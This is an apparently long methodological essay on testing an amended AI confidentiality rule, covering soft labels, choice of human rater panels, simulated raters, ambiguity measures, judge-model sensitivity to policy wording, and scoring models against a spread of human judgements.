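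A drawback of repeated labelling is that a dataset with 100 votes per item becomes 100 times larger. Its lead also depended on the measure of success. When lawyers compared pairs of outputs from the Llama models, soft labels ranked first of 13 methods, majority labels fourth and repeated labelling eighth. That ranking comes from one dataset, and Kurniawan and colleagues advise caution about it.

Neither of the two leading methods uses the raters' identities, so the comparison is good evidence for keeping all the votes but not for recording who cast them. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) does find some value in linking votes to raters. It reports that models trained on groups of like-minded raters outperformed both majority labels and separate models of each rater. For a tester, the main reason to record who cast each vote is to find mistakes and groups of raters who consistently vote together.

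How much soft labels help also depends on the case. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) found that soft labels brought models' predictions closer to human judgements on items where people disagreed. On other items, training on majority labels mostly worked about as well. If this holds for rules, a judge model would learn little more from the soft labels for the dispatcher and the marketing firm than from "permitted" and "not permitted".

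### Cost, privacy and false precision

Once testers have paid for a soft label, keeping the individual answers costs almost nothing more, because nearly all the expense is in collecting the votes. Twenty raters judging four cases under two versions make 160 judgements, and a realistic test would have hundreds of cases.

They can also save money by starting with three raters and adding more where those three differ. *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP* (Inoshita and Ueno, 2026) describes a set of Reddit comments whose creators added raters this way. The shortcut will miss some contested cases. If 30 per cent of people would tell the sister where the user is staying, three raters picked at random will all agree 37 per cent of the time.

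Privacy is a more serious objection, because a record of one person's verdicts on overdoses, drinking and family quarrels reveals a good deal about that person's values. Removing names may not be enough when the panel is small. Leonardelli and colleagues describe a set of Arabic tweets judged for sexism by three people, who are listed as a conservative man, a moderate woman and a liberal woman. Anyone who knew the team could probably work out who had said what. Testers can replace names with codes, store the key separately, keep the linked answers inside the project and publish only the counts. Written reasons need checking before release because people mention their jobs and families in them. Raters should know about these risks and protections before they start, or they may give the answers they would like their employer to see.

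The last objection is that "0.55" looks more exact than it is. If the raters are a random sample from a larger group, the standard error of the share is √(p(1−p)/n). For case B, that is 0.11 with twenty raters and would be 0.22 with five. Even with twenty, a rough 95 per cent interval runs from 0.33 to 0.77, so the testers can't tell which answer most of the larger group would give. Halving the standard error takes four times as many raters.

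A majority label doesn't avoid this problem. If 55 per cent of the larger group would allow disclosure, a panel of five will vote against it about 41 per cent of the time, and the label won't show how close the vote was. Small panels also understate disagreement. On average, the score 4p(1−p) comes out at (n−1)/n of its true value, which is a fifth too low with five raters and a twentieth too low with twenty. Testers who compare panels of different sizes should divide each score by (n−1)/n.

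Training can also suffer when soft labels come from small panels. In *Same Target, Different Basins*, Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026) trained image classifiers on soft labels built from 5, 10, 25 or 50 votes per picture. These classifiers were slightly worse at predicting the full spread of human answers than classifiers trained on the same votes one at a time. With all the votes, the two methods did equally well. Each setting had only five trials, too few for any single difference to survive a correction for multiple comparisons.

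The formula for the standard error gives zero when everybody agrees, but the twenty refusals for the marketing firm don't prove that nobody would answer differently. Kang and Mussmann (2026), in *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation*, handle unanimous votes by adding one imaginary vote to each side. The share for case D then becomes 1 in 22, or about 0.05. With five unanimous raters it would be 1 in 7, or about 0.14. Testers should report the raw counts next to any share, so that readers can see whether "0" came from five people or twenty.

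These figures assume the testers drew the panel at random from the people whose judgement matters. A team that recruits twenty colleagues from its own office can apply the same formula, but the result won't show how much those colleagues differ from everyone else.

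## Who should judge the cases, and can language models stand in for people?

Suppose the developer shows case B, in which a bus company asks about a driver's drinking, to five groups of people instead of one. Their votes, also invented, come out like this under the new version:

| Panel | "Permitted" | What a split within the panel shows |
|---|---|---|
| People who wrote the amendment | 5 of 5 | The authors meant different things by the same words |
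| Trained policy reviewers | 15 of 20 | The text and the reviewers' training together don't settle the case |
| Affected people: bus drivers | 6 of 20 | People with the same stake still read the rule differently |
| Affected people: bus passengers | 16 of 20 | The same, for the opposite stake |
| General public | 11 of 20 | Ordinary readers don't get a single meaning from the words |

The people who wrote the exception agree because they remember what they meant. They are therefore the best source on its purpose but a poor test of its wording, since they can fill gaps in the text from memory. If they are unanimous and the public is split, the wording has probably failed to convey the intention.

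Specialists share habits of reading, so their disagreements show what training leaves unsettled, which can be a lot. *Venire* (Koshy, Choi and colleagues, 2024) describes an audit in which moderators who reviewed the same Reddit comments disagreed on 23 per cent of them (a kappa of 0.46). Specialists may also disagree because they learned different methods. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Does judicial disagreement imply ambiguity?* suggests that a judge should give weight to other judges' votes only when the judges share relevant parts of an interpretive framework. If ten reviewers go by a rule's wording and ten by its purpose, a ten-ten split may show only that the company trained them in two ways.

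Drivers and passengers have opposite interests in case B, and their votes may partly reflect what they want the rule to require. But they also know things that the other panels don't, such as how often depots test their drivers. Affected people are rarely a single group, so a tester who recruits only one side will mistake its view for the view of everyone affected.

Courts face a similar choice about whose reading to follow. When judges interpret statutes, they could apply the rules of thumb that lawmakers have in mind (the inside view) or those that guide an ordinary person's understanding (the outside view). To study the outside view, Tobia, Slocum and Nourse (2022), in *Statutory Interpretation From the Outside*, asked 4,500 people in the United States and a sample of law students to judge hypothetical scenarios. Such a survey can establish how ordinary people read a rule, but it cannot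 settle whether their reading should prevail over the lawmakers', because that is a question of authority.

For a company's own rule, the developer has the strongest claim to decide what compliance means, because it can change the text. But if the rule has been published, users have relied on their own understanding of the words. The man who told the assistant where he was staying, for example, never saw the drafting notes. It is reasonable to have trained reviewers supply the expected answers under the developer's authority, and to run panels of users and affected people alongside them. The testers should keep each group's votes separate. Pooling all 85 votes in the table would give 53 for "permitted", a share of 0.62 that describes none of the five groups and depends on how many people the testers recruited from each.

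### Choosing the jury openly

Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, object that developers usually don't notice they are choosing whose judgments count. A classifier trained on majority labels reproduces the view of whichever group was largest among the raters. The paper's method instead uses a dataset of online comments that records who rated each one, and trains a model to predict how each of those people would rate a new comment. The developer then chooses the make-up of a jury, for example six men and six women, divided equally among four ethnic groups. The program draws raters to match, predicts their ratings and averages them. It repeats this with new draws and takes the median of the averages. The repeated draws also show how often another jury of the same make-up would have decided differently.

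Eighteen moderators of online communities composed juries this way. Non-White people had 2.9 times as much representation on these juries as in the original dataset, and non-binary people had 31.5 times as much. Using the juries changed 14 per cent of the classifications. Predictions of individual jurors' ratings were off by 0.62 points on average, compared with 1.05 for a standard model that predicts the same combined rating for everyone.

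A developer can also compute the smallest change in the jury's composition that would reverse its verdict, as Gordon and colleagues do. In Case B, with the shares in the table held fixed, a jury of six drivers and six passengers has an expected share for "permitted" of (6 × 0.3 + 6 × 0.8) / 12 = 0.55. The share is 0.51 with seven drivers and 0.47 with eight, so replacing two passengers with drivers is enough to flip the majority label.

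Testers won't have enough votes on an amended rule to train a model of each rater, but they can still borrow the idea by recording each rater's group, stating the intended jury composition before they see any votes, and working out how much the result depends on that composition. Filling a jury seat with "a woman" or "a driver" does not guarantee a particular reading of "needed", however. Koshy and colleagues note that in Gordon and colleagues' own tests, demographic information added little to the predictions of toxicity ratings.

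### Asking people whether the rule is ambiguous

The panel's answers would be hard to use if we asked them whether the new wording is ambiguous, though this would be less work than having them judge cases. *Ambiguity about Ambiguity* (Farnsworth, Guzior and Malani, 2010) shows why. A reader may call a text ambiguous because they are unsure what it means, or because they think ordinary readers would disagree about it. In the second sense, a text can be ambiguous even if every reader is certain what it means.

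In a survey of nearly 1,000 law students, policy preferences biased students' answers when they were asked whether they themselves found a statute ambiguous, but not when they were asked whether ordinary readers of English would agree about its meaning.

Preferences also affect verdicts. In *Policy Preferences and Legal Interpretation* (Cambridge University Press, online 2022), people read statutes and said how they should apply to simple cases. The results suggest that people struggle to separate what a statute means from what they want it to do. Asking how an ordinary reader would interpret the text helped here too.

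If testers ask each rater how an ordinary reader would apply the confidentiality rule, the votes measure raters' predictions of other people's verdicts instead of their own verdicts. Suppose a narrow majority of the public would allow the disclosure in case B, and all twenty raters guess this correctly. All twenty would answer "permitted", even if their own verdicts split eleven to nine. The question is useful after raters have given their own verdicts. A rater who writes "not permitted, but most people would say permitted" tells testers that the case is contested, which the verdict alone would not.

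### Measuring ambiguity by its consequences

*A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) introduces a measure called DELTA, which requires a set of policies, a set of cases and a set of raters. Under this measure, a policy is ambiguous to the extent that the raters disagree about what it implies for the cases.

For every pair of policy and case, each rater answers whether the policy permits the action and whether the policy prohibits it. Logically, the two answers should be opposites, but people don't always answer that way. If a school prohibits students from using AI for their homework, and a student uses AI to quiz herself on the course material, the policy doesn't address what she did, so a rater may reasonably answer no to both questions.

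Each rater's two answers give a judgement x = (q + (1 − q′)) / 2, where q is 1 if the rater says the policy permits the case and q′ is 1 if the rater says it prohibits it. So x is 1 for a clear "permitted", 0 for a clear "prohibited" and 0.5 if the rater gives the same answer to both questions. The disagreement on a case is d = 4x̄(1 − x̄), where x̄ is the panel's average judgement. This is the same formula as the normalised disagreement score. A policy's DELTA score is the average of d over all the cases.

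The formula splits exactly into two parts:

d = (4/n) Σ xₖ(1 − xₖ) + 4s²

Here n is the number of raters, xₖ is rater k's judgement and s² is the variance of the judgements across the panel. The first part is disagreement within raters, which comes entirely from those who answered 0.5, and the second is disagreement between raters. Suppose that in case B eight raters answer "permitted", six "prohibited" and six neither (0.5). The average is 0.55 and d is 0.99, as in the vote of eleven to nine. Of this, 0.30 comes from raters who could not place the case and 0.69 from disagreement between raters. In the original vote, where everyone gave a clear answer, the whole 0.99 would come from the second part.

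This distinguishes an unsure panel from a divided one without asking anyone the same question again a month later. The total can mislead, however. If all twenty raters agree that a rule doesn't address a case, every x is 0.5 and d reaches its maximum of 1. Dong and colleagues count this as ambiguity because the policy doesn't determine an answer. A tester would probably call it a gap in the rule that everyone recognises, and should report the two parts separately.

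DELTA suits amended rules because it compares alternative texts on the same cases. For the first panel's votes on the four confidentiality cases, the old version scores 0.185 and the new one 0.505, assuming each rater's two answers were consistent. The exception therefore made the rule more ambiguous for these cases and raters. Dong and colleagues stress that the scores are only relative. For example, adding four cases as easy as the marketing firm case would halve both numbers.

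### Do simulated raters disagree where people do?

Judging every case against every version takes a lot of human time, so Dong and colleagues also built an automated form of the measure. GPT-5 generates the raters in opposed pairs, such as a university administrator and a student activist. Each identity is first expanded into a short paragraph about that person's values and concerns, because a model told only to play a role gave a narrow range of answers. A cheaper model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then answers the two questions in character. GPT-5 can also write the cases, by looking for situations that comply with one policy and violate another.

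To see whether the simulation resembled real disagreement, the researchers wrote 20 university policies on speech. Some were precise, such as a ban on expression that is directed at inciting imminent lawless action and likely to produce it. Others had almost no content ("The university affirms its commitment to truth"). The 20 cases came from real campus controversies. Thirty people judged each policy, ten each from self-identified Republicans, Democrats and Independents. Each of the 300 participants applied two policies to all 20 cases. The researchers replaced the seven per cent who failed an attention check. The instructions told participants to act "like a referee applying the rules of a game" and to set aside their views of both the speech and the policy. Röttger and colleagues would call this a prescriptive task, and the wording is worth copying.

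The simulated and human scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.48, which Dong and colleagues call moderate. (Spearman's measure compares two rankings, with 1 for identical order and 0 for no relation.) This estimate is imprecise because it rests on only 20 policies. If those were a random sample of policies, a standard approximation would put the true correlation anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.75. The paper's confidence intervals are based on resampling the human raters, so they don't include the error from having so few policies. Chance variation in the human scores will also have lowered the measured correlation somewhat.

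Testing an amendment is harder than the task in this study. The 20 policies ranged from legal tests to platitudes, whereas two versions of one rule may differ by ten words. A simulation that ranks very different texts moderately well could easily fail to rank two similar ones correctly.

Direct ratings from a model matched the human scores far less closely than the simulated panel did. In one baseline, a model rated each policy's ambiguity from 1 to 7. In another, it was asked to imagine plausible scenarios and rate how far people with diverse views would disagree about them. The researchers then created 20 policies about the 1999 Australian referendum on becoming a republic. Ten sounded vague but would lead two opposed groups to the same verdicts, and ten sounded concrete but depended on a term that the groups understood differently. The simulated panel ranked the first ten as the least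 ambiguous, and both kinds of direct rating produced nearly the reverse order.

That second result is weaker than it looks, because the researchers had written the simulated raters to disagree over exactly those terms. It shows that style can distort a direct rating, but not that a simulated panel would discover a disagreement nobody had built into it. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that someone could construct examples to defeat their method too.

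The paper lists other limits. The human comparison covers one subject in one country and balances the raters only by party. Each person judged two policies, while each simulated rater judged all 20. Models playing a role can misrepresent the group they stand for, particularly if that group is rare in their training data. The simulated rankings also stabilise quickly, which is easy to mistake for accuracy. With ten cases and ten simulated raters, the average correlation with the full simulated ranking was already 0.87. That figure compares the simulation with itself, so testers can use it to decide when to stop adding simulated raters, but not to judge whether real people would agree with them.

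Dong and colleagues used the simulated scores to test whether vague drafting lets people with different views support the same text, as its defenders often claim. In four public consultations, on ride-hailing in Taiwan and climate policy in Austria, more ambiguous statements did not reliably win more support across opposing groups. No human panel checked the ambiguity scores in those consultations, so this is only weak evidence that leaving "needed" vague won't make the exception more popular.

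### Models that apply the same principles

A simpler substitute for a human panel is a set of different models, each giving its own reading. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, measured how far such readings agree. They used *constitutions*, here meaning lists of plain-language principles meant to explain why people preferred one chatbot answer to another. Six models each decided whether a principle applied to a pair of answers and, if so, which answer it favoured. When two models both labelled the principle as applicable, they chose the same answer 73.0 per cent of the time.

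Different models agreed 73 per cent of the time, which is about 46 per cent of the way from the 50 per cent expected by chance to perfect agreement. Repeated runs of one model agreed with each other only 80.5 per cent of the time, so more than 19 of the 27 points of disagreement between models would be expected from a single model answering twice. If a panel of six models splits on case B, the models may differ in interpretation much less than the votes suggest.

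(The paper contains a second figure of about 73 per cent that is easy to confuse with the first. A model given a whole constitution reached the same verdict as a simple majority vote over its principles in 73.4 per cent of comparisons. That measures how much depends on the method of combining principles. Rewriting the principles raised it to 78.4 per cent.)

Models also differ about whether a rule needs interpretation. Rhodes (2026, *Not Self-Decidable*) had four models from three companies sort individual requirements into those that a fixed check can settle, such as keeping logs for 24 months, and those that need judgement, such as whether a disclosure is adequate. On clear examples, agreement between pairs of models (kappa) was 0.92 to 0.99. On 231 requirements drawn from the EU AI Act and guidance from FINRA, a US financial regulator, it was 0.20 to 0.50. GPT-4o treated 74 per cent of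 the checkable requirements as matters of judgement, while Llama 3.1 treated 37 per cent of those needing judgement as checkable.

Rhodes, who works for the company Confidential Core AI, describes these contradictions as confident, but the protocol did not allow a model to hedge, so any contradiction would have looked confident. The task also differs from applying a rule to a case, and another model supplied most of the reference answers. More usefully for testers, when all four models called a requirement from the regulations checkable, the reference answer agreed 97 per cent of the time. For an AI agent's operating rules, which resemble a developer's own amendment more than a statute does, the figure dropped to 83 per cent because the models tended to make the same mistake.

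*Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2026) found that models' answers to questions of legal interpretation correlated at best moderately with human answers, and that small changes to the format of a question could change the models' answers a great deal.

### Hidden ambiguity

*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) describes a problem that better agreement between models would not solve. In *ambiguity collapse*, a model settles on one of a word's several legitimate readings without the argument by which people would normally decide. One example is an insurance dispute over whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping". The judge, Kevin Newsom, consulted ChatGPT, which said that it could. With other prompts, models gave the opposite answer. Either answer reads like a report of what the word means and gives the reader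 no sign that the other reading was available.

They have two main objections to this. First, the user loses sight of the alternatives. Second, a judge who chooses a reading has to give reasons and can be overturned on appeal, but when a model chooses, the decision passes to the company that built it, which gives no reasons and hears no appeals. They therefore criticise work that uses panels of models to revise rules until the models agree. If reasonable people differ about a principle, they argue, agreement among models is a false consensus and may be more worrying than open disagreement.

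The paper is a conceptual argument with examples and doesn't measure how often models do this. It also acknowledges that a model often has to pick one reading to be useful. A simulated panel, which is designed to bring out several readings, answers the first objection only if the simulated raters differ in the ways that people do, and a correlation of 0.48 is limited evidence for that. It doesn't answer the second objection, because the model that invents the raters also determines which points of view are on the panel and how many raters hold each one.

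### What simulated raters can do

The best-supported use of a model is to choose which cases people should review. Koshy and colleagues trained a model on human decisions to predict which comments would divide a team of moderators, and sent only those to a panel. In simulations with toxicity ratings, reviewing a third of the comments made decisions nearly as consistent as reviewing all of them. When crowdworkers applied a real rule from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, 60 per cent of the comments had to be reviewed to reach similar consistency. The model still predicted controversial comments there about as well as a human rater did.

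That model had past decisions to learn from, and a new amendment has none. Simulated raters don't need past decisions, but Dong and colleagues tested them only on ranking whole policies, with scores averaged over cases. Nobody seems to have tested whether they can pick out the contested cases under an amended rule. Using them for this is an extrapolation, but a fairly safe one, because the testers can check the results as they go. Suppose simulated raters disagree on 60 of 200 cases. The testers give a human panel all 60, along with 35 drawn at random from the other 140. If people disagree on three of the 35, about twelve of the 140 are probably contested, and the testers can decide whether that is too many.

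The evidence does not yet support using simulated votes as the soft label itself. A ranking of policies by disagreement does not show which answer most people would give, because a simulated share of 0.30 and a human share of 0.70 produce the same score. The simulated share also depends on the mix of invented raters, just as the jury's verdict on the bus company depended on the number of drivers. Dong and colleagues warn that simulated raters could lend "a veneer of stakeholder consultation" to a process in which nobody was consulted. If the testers keep simulated votes, they should label each one with the name of the model and the description of the person it simulated, and leave it out of the human count.

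## How can the effect of the amendment be separated from noise in the judgements?

Under the old version of the confidentiality rule, one of twenty raters would have let the assistant tell the bus company about the driver's drinking. Under the new version, eleven would. The amendment may not explain the whole difference, because people also change their answers when the rule stays the same. In *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, Xiao and Cai (2026) found 279 groups of identical inputs with conflicting labels in PolicyGuardBench, a dataset labelled for whether a web agent broke a policy. Raters may also react to a new phrasing that means the same as the old one. Testers have to measure both effects before they attribute any of the difference to the amendment.

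They can do this in two sessions a few weeks apart:

1. Fix the case descriptions before anyone judges them. If a description turns out to lack a fact, add it and collect new judgements under both versions.
2. Write an *equivalent rewording* of each version, meaning a new wording that should leave every verdict unchanged. For the new version it might be "Unless this is needed to prevent serious harm to someone, the assistant must not pass on what a user has told it". Ask people outside the panel to check that the meaning is the same.
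3. Remove version numbers, dates and tracked changes from every text.
4. Split the panel at random. In the first session, half the raters judge every case under the old version and half under the new.
5. In the second session, each rater judges every case under the version they haven't seen. They also judge a random fifth of the cases again under their first text, and another fifth under its equivalent rewording.
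6. Shuffle the cases separately for each rater, print the relevant text above each case, and ask the same question throughout.
7. Store the rater, text, session and position with every answer.

With 200 cases, each rater makes 480 judgements. The random split matters because events between sessions can also change judgements. If everyone judged the old version first and a drunk bus driver then made the news, any effect of the news would look like an effect of the amendment.

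Suppose raters change 10 per cent of their answers on contested cases when they see the same text again, and 12 per cent when they see the equivalent rewording. The rewording then adds little to ordinary noise. In case B, half the panel changed their answers between versions, which is 40 percentage points above the 10 per cent baseline. The baseline should come from contested cases, because hardly anyone will change their answer about the marketing firm.

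### What the two totals hide

Linked answers show who changed in case B:

| | New version: "permitted" | New version: "not permitted" |
|---|---|---|
| Old version: "permitted" | 1 | 0 |
| Old version: "not permitted" | 10 | 9 |

If the amendment made no difference, each change would be equally likely to go either way, and the chance of all ten going the same way would be 2 × 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.002. This calculation is called McNemar's test. For the worried sister, five changes to "permitted" and none back would give 0.06, which is much weaker evidence. Testers who run this calculation on 200 cases should expect a few small values by chance.

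The totals of one and eleven would also fit a different table, in which the one rater who permitted disclosure now forbids it and eleven others now permit it. At most one rater can have switched from permitting to forbidding, because only one permitted disclosure to begin with. When the old version had already split the panel, many more switches could cancel out in the totals.

In another invented request, (E), the user's pharmacist asks whether he has mentioned any allergies. Six of the twenty raters would answer her under each version of the rule, so the totals show no effect, but eight raters changed their answers. Four would answer only under the amended version, because they think an allergic reaction is serious harm. Another four would answer only under the original. They used to assume that the user would want his pharmacist to know, but now reason that a drafter who wrote down one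 exception did not want any others. The drafter would probably want to hear from these four, because the exception made them stricter.

### One panel or two?

Two separate panels cannot produce that table, because nobody would have judged both versions. They also give a less precise estimate of the change. With n raters who each judge both versions, the standard error of the change in the share is √((c − d²)/n), where c is the share of raters who changed and d is the net change. With two separate panels of n raters each, it is √((p₁(1−p₁) + p₂(1−p₂))/n), where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares.

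In case B, sharing a panel hardly reduces the standard error (0.11, against 0.12 with separate panels), because half the panel changed their judgement. Now suppose eight of twenty raters permit some other disclosure under the old version and nine permit it under the new one, because one person changed their judgement. The standard error is then 0.05 with a shared panel and 0.16 with separate ones, and each separate panel would need about 200 people to bring it down to 0.05. A shared panel therefore helps most with cases that an amendment should not affect.

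The drawback is that anyone who sees both texts can spot the added words. Some raters will guess that the testers expect a change and alter their answers to oblige, which would exaggerate the amendment's effect. Others will stick to their first answer to look consistent, which would hide some of it. We can only guess how large these biases would be for a ten-word exception.

The two-session design lets testers check whether seeing both versions exaggerates the effect. In the first session each rater has seen only one version, so the two halves are separate panels. Ten raters per half are too few to measure the effect on any single case, but testers can average over all 200 cases. If the difference between the halves is much smaller than the change within raters, seeing both versions has probably exaggerated the effect.

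### Relabelling at Pinterest

*Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026) describes a content moderation system that ties every label to a version of the policy that nobody can edit afterwards. After an amendment, specialists relabel the company's reference set under the new text. The team then counts how many items moved from each old label to each new one, before changing any of the models or instructions that enforce the policy. Finally, the team tests human moderators and language models against only the new labels.

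With the map, a policy team can see what its amendment has done before users are affected, which is a good reason to copy the practice. But the map doesn't isolate the amendment's effect, because the old labels come from an earlier round and the comparison includes any drift in how the specialists read the unchanged parts of the policy. Tian and colleagues do not say whether the same specialists labelled both rounds, and they describe no relabelling under unchanged text. They do have such a control for models. They periodically rerun the same model and prompt on the same version of the reference set, and treat any significant change as a sign of a technical fault.

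The specialists also settle on one label for each item. Like any hard label, this removes the spread of judgements, so a map of the confidentiality cases would show the same change for the dispatcher and the bus company. Pinterest does measure agreement among its labellers, and treats low agreement as a sign of an ambiguous policy or poor training.

### Do judge models react to the wording?

If testers use a judge model to apply both versions to thousands of responses, the model needs the same controls. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, test such models against three principles:

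- An equivalent rewording of the policy should change no more verdicts than running the same prompt again.
- A stricter or more lenient policy should change verdicts in the expected direction, and in proportion to the change.
- Verdicts that remain unstable should be on ambiguous cases.

A model that ignored the policy would pass any test of equivalent rewordings, so the strict and lenient texts are needed to catch it.

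Each judge read a policy and a record of what an AI agent had done, then answered "safe" or "unsafe". The policy listed six kinds of unsafe behaviour, such as sharing user data without authorisation. GPT-5.4 reworded the policy five ways. Three versions were supposed to be equivalent to the original (different syntax, synonyms, and exceptions moved to the front). The other two softened "must not" to "should avoid" or described safe behaviour before unsafe behaviour. For the larger change, judges had to answer "unsafe" when in doubt under the strict policy, and lean towards "safe" under the lenient one.

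Three people checked whether each equivalent rewording preserved the strength of the duty, its scope, its exceptions, who has to justify an action, the default in case of doubt, and how serious a risk must be. A rewording passed only if all three found all six preserved. On the first attempt 97 per cent passed, and the model rewrote the rest until they passed too.

The procedure is careful, but the paper's own examples show how hard it is to reword a clause without changing its meaning. The original clause says the agent "must not share private information without verified authorization". The version with the exception at the front says that sharing is acceptable once someone has verified authorisation. This makes authorisation sufficient for sharing, when the original only made it necessary. A judge that read both versions correctly could therefore reach different verdicts.

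Weng and colleagues measured the baseline noise by running each identical prompt three times at temperature zero, the setting meant to minimise randomness, and counting how often two runs disagreed. They subtracted this rate from the share of verdicts that flipped under a rewording. Without the subtraction, GPT-5.4-mini would have looked almost as sensitive to rewording as Gemini 3 Flash (7.9 against 8.7 per cent of verdicts flipped), although most of GPT-5.4-mini's flips were noise.

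| Judge | Identical runs disagree | Excess flips, equivalent rewordings | Flips, strict to lenient | Share of flips on clear cases under equivalent rewordings | Summary score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1% | 61.5% | 18% | 0.70 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 32.0% | 31% | 0.47 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 70.5% | 43% | 0.28 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% | 35.0% | 29% | 0.03 to 0.41 |
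| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | −0.8% | 59.0% | 31% | 0.54 |

(Gemini has a range because many of its answers were unreadable, and the lower score counts each unreadable answer to an equivalent rewording as a flip.)

For the four smaller judges, switching from the strict policy to the lenient one flipped 32 to 71 per cent of verdicts, and all but one of those flips went from "unsafe" to "safe". The paper's headline figure for equivalent rewordings is up to 9.1 per cent above the baseline, from DeepSeek when the exceptions were moved to the front, though its table also shows 10.4 per cent for Gemini under changed syntax. Even Gemini's verdicts flipped more than three times as often under the real change as under the cosmetic ones, so the results don't support the abstract's description of the two reactions as comparable in strength. But an amendment usually alters one clause, not the whole policy,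 and a wording effect near 9 per cent could easily hide the effect of a single clause.

The other prominent result is that, of all flips under the five rewordings, 18 to 43 per cent occurred on clear cases under equivalent rewordings. This share includes ordinary noise, and Weng and colleagues call it an upper bound because moving an exception may make a duty more noticeable. Without the rewordings that move an exception, the share is 15 to 34 per cent. It also depends on the mix of tests. Three of the five rewordings were equivalent and between half and three quarters of the cases were clear, so 30 to 45 per cent of flips would have fallen in this category if they had been spread evenly. The flip rate on clear cases alone, minus the baseline, is better evidence, and it was 2.7 to 6.5 per cent across the four smaller judges.

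The results for GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model, come from a later revision of the paper. Equivalent rewordings flipped no more of its verdicts than reruns did, and all its flips from strict to lenient went the expected way. The paper still rates it "Fragile" because 31 per cent of its flips were on clear cases under equivalent rewordings. Since reruns flipped at least as many verdicts, noise alone could account for those flips, and I think the model is an inconsistent judge rather than one sensitive to the wording.

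In one of the benchmarks, each case has two human labels, one under a strict standard and one under a lenient standard, and a case is "clear" if the two match. Switching from the strict to the lenient standard should therefore not have changed the judgements on clear cases, but it flipped 30 to 68 per cent of them. This may be partly because the human labellers worked from different texts. Still, counting only the direction of flips would give a perfect score to a judge that responded to the confidentiality exception by permitting everything, including the marketing firm's request.

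A flip isn't necessarily an error, either. In one example, an agent had correctly refused an illegal request. The judge called the refusal unsafe in every rerun with the original wording, but corrected its verdict to safe when the exception was moved to the front of the policy.

Weng and colleagues propose that benchmarks publish a *Judge Card* with these results. It names the model version, date, policy, output format and number of reruns, and reports the baseline, the flips of each kind and any unreadable answers. It ends with a summary score:

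score = max(0, 1 − 5 × (0.4E + 0.3(1 − D) + 0.3U))

E is the excess flip rate under equivalent rewordings (or 0 if negative), D is the share of strict-to-lenient flips in the expected direction, and U is the share of flips on clear cases under equivalent rewordings. The researchers chose the weights and the factor of 5 themselves. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the entire deduction comes from U, the component that includes noise, so the separate results are more useful than the total.

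The card applies only to the policy tested, so an amended rule needs a new card. Under a second policy, GPT-5.4-mini's excess went from the smallest of the four smaller judges to the largest, at 6.1 per cent. Adding irrelevant notes, such as a version number and a review date, changed 2.5 to 10.5 per cent of verdicts before any subtraction for noise, mostly towards "unsafe". Testers should therefore also strip such notes from the texts given to models.

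### A changed rule or a corrected label?

Expected answers also change when someone corrects an earlier mistake. Xiao and Cai audited nine public benchmarks that test whether models apply written rules, and found wrong reference answers, faulty scoring programs and labels that the supplied text did not support. Models helped with the review and no domain experts took part, so the audit documents particular faults but gives no overall error rate.

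One tax form says to subtract one line from another and enter zero if the result is negative, but the benchmark's program kept the negative number. In one case the subtraction gives −1,090, so the program expected a refund of $387 when, according to the form, the taxpayer owed $703. Correcting this fault changed 27 of 300 reference answers. The rule had not changed, so Xiao and Cai could rescore the responses they already had, and each of three models gained 15 to 25 accepted answers.

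For the referral-abuse task in SOP-Bench, the maintainers changed the rule and kept the labels. One account scored four points for "No Violation" and three for "Misleading Ad Copy", a category that requires closing the account. The old rule chose the category with the highest score, so the correct decision was no action, but the stored label was closure. The amended rule gives priority to eligible categories that require closure. Nine of the 200 labels had contradicted the old rule and two other cases were ties, but all 200 labels match the new rule. A maintainer called the change a clarification, but the same facts now lead to a different decision. A model that answered "no action" for this account under the old rule was right and should not be marked wrong under the new one.

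| What changed | What to do with the old label | What to do with old responses |
|---|---|---|
| The rule | Keep it for the old version if it was correct, and label the new version separately | Keep them with the old version and collect new ones |
| The label only | Replace it | Rescore them |
| The scoring program only | Keep it | Rescore them |
| The case description | Judge the case again | Collect new ones |

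A mismatch between a label and a rule doesn't show which of them to change. In τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, the airline's policy offers insured passengers a full refund if they cancel for health or weather reasons, but a stored answer allows a refund for other reasons. Some auditors treat such mismatches as labelling errors. Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyBank*, instead treat the label as what the airline really wants and clarify the policy. Only the organisation that owns the rule can say whether the label or the rule should change.

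The testers also have to check the panel's answers under both versions in the same way before comparing them, and record the reason whenever they change an answer. In case B, after the testers corrected mistakes and supplied missing facts, the panel voted fourteen to six for permission under the new version. If the testers compared those fourteen votes with the one uncorrected vote for permission under the old version, they would credit the amendment with thirteen extra permissions, although three of them came from correcting the answers and the questions.

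## How is a model scored against a spread of judgements?

Suppose the testers ask three models, many times each, whether the new version of the confidentiality rule permits each disclosure. This table gives each model's share of "permitted" answers next to the panel's shares from its first count:

| Case | Panel, old version | Panel, new version | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: dispatcher | 0.10 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
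| B: bus company | 0.05 | 0.55 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| C: worried sister | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| D: marketing firm | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |

X always gives the majority's answer, and Y comes close to the panel's split. Z gives exactly the shares that the panel gave under the old version, as though nobody had added the exception. The common measures rate the three models very differently:

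| Measure | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy against the majority | 4/4 | 4/4 | 2/4 |
| Mean Manhattan distance | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Mean squared distance | 0.15 | 0.005 | 0.52 |
| Mean cross-entropy (bits) | infinite | 0.57 | 1.73 |
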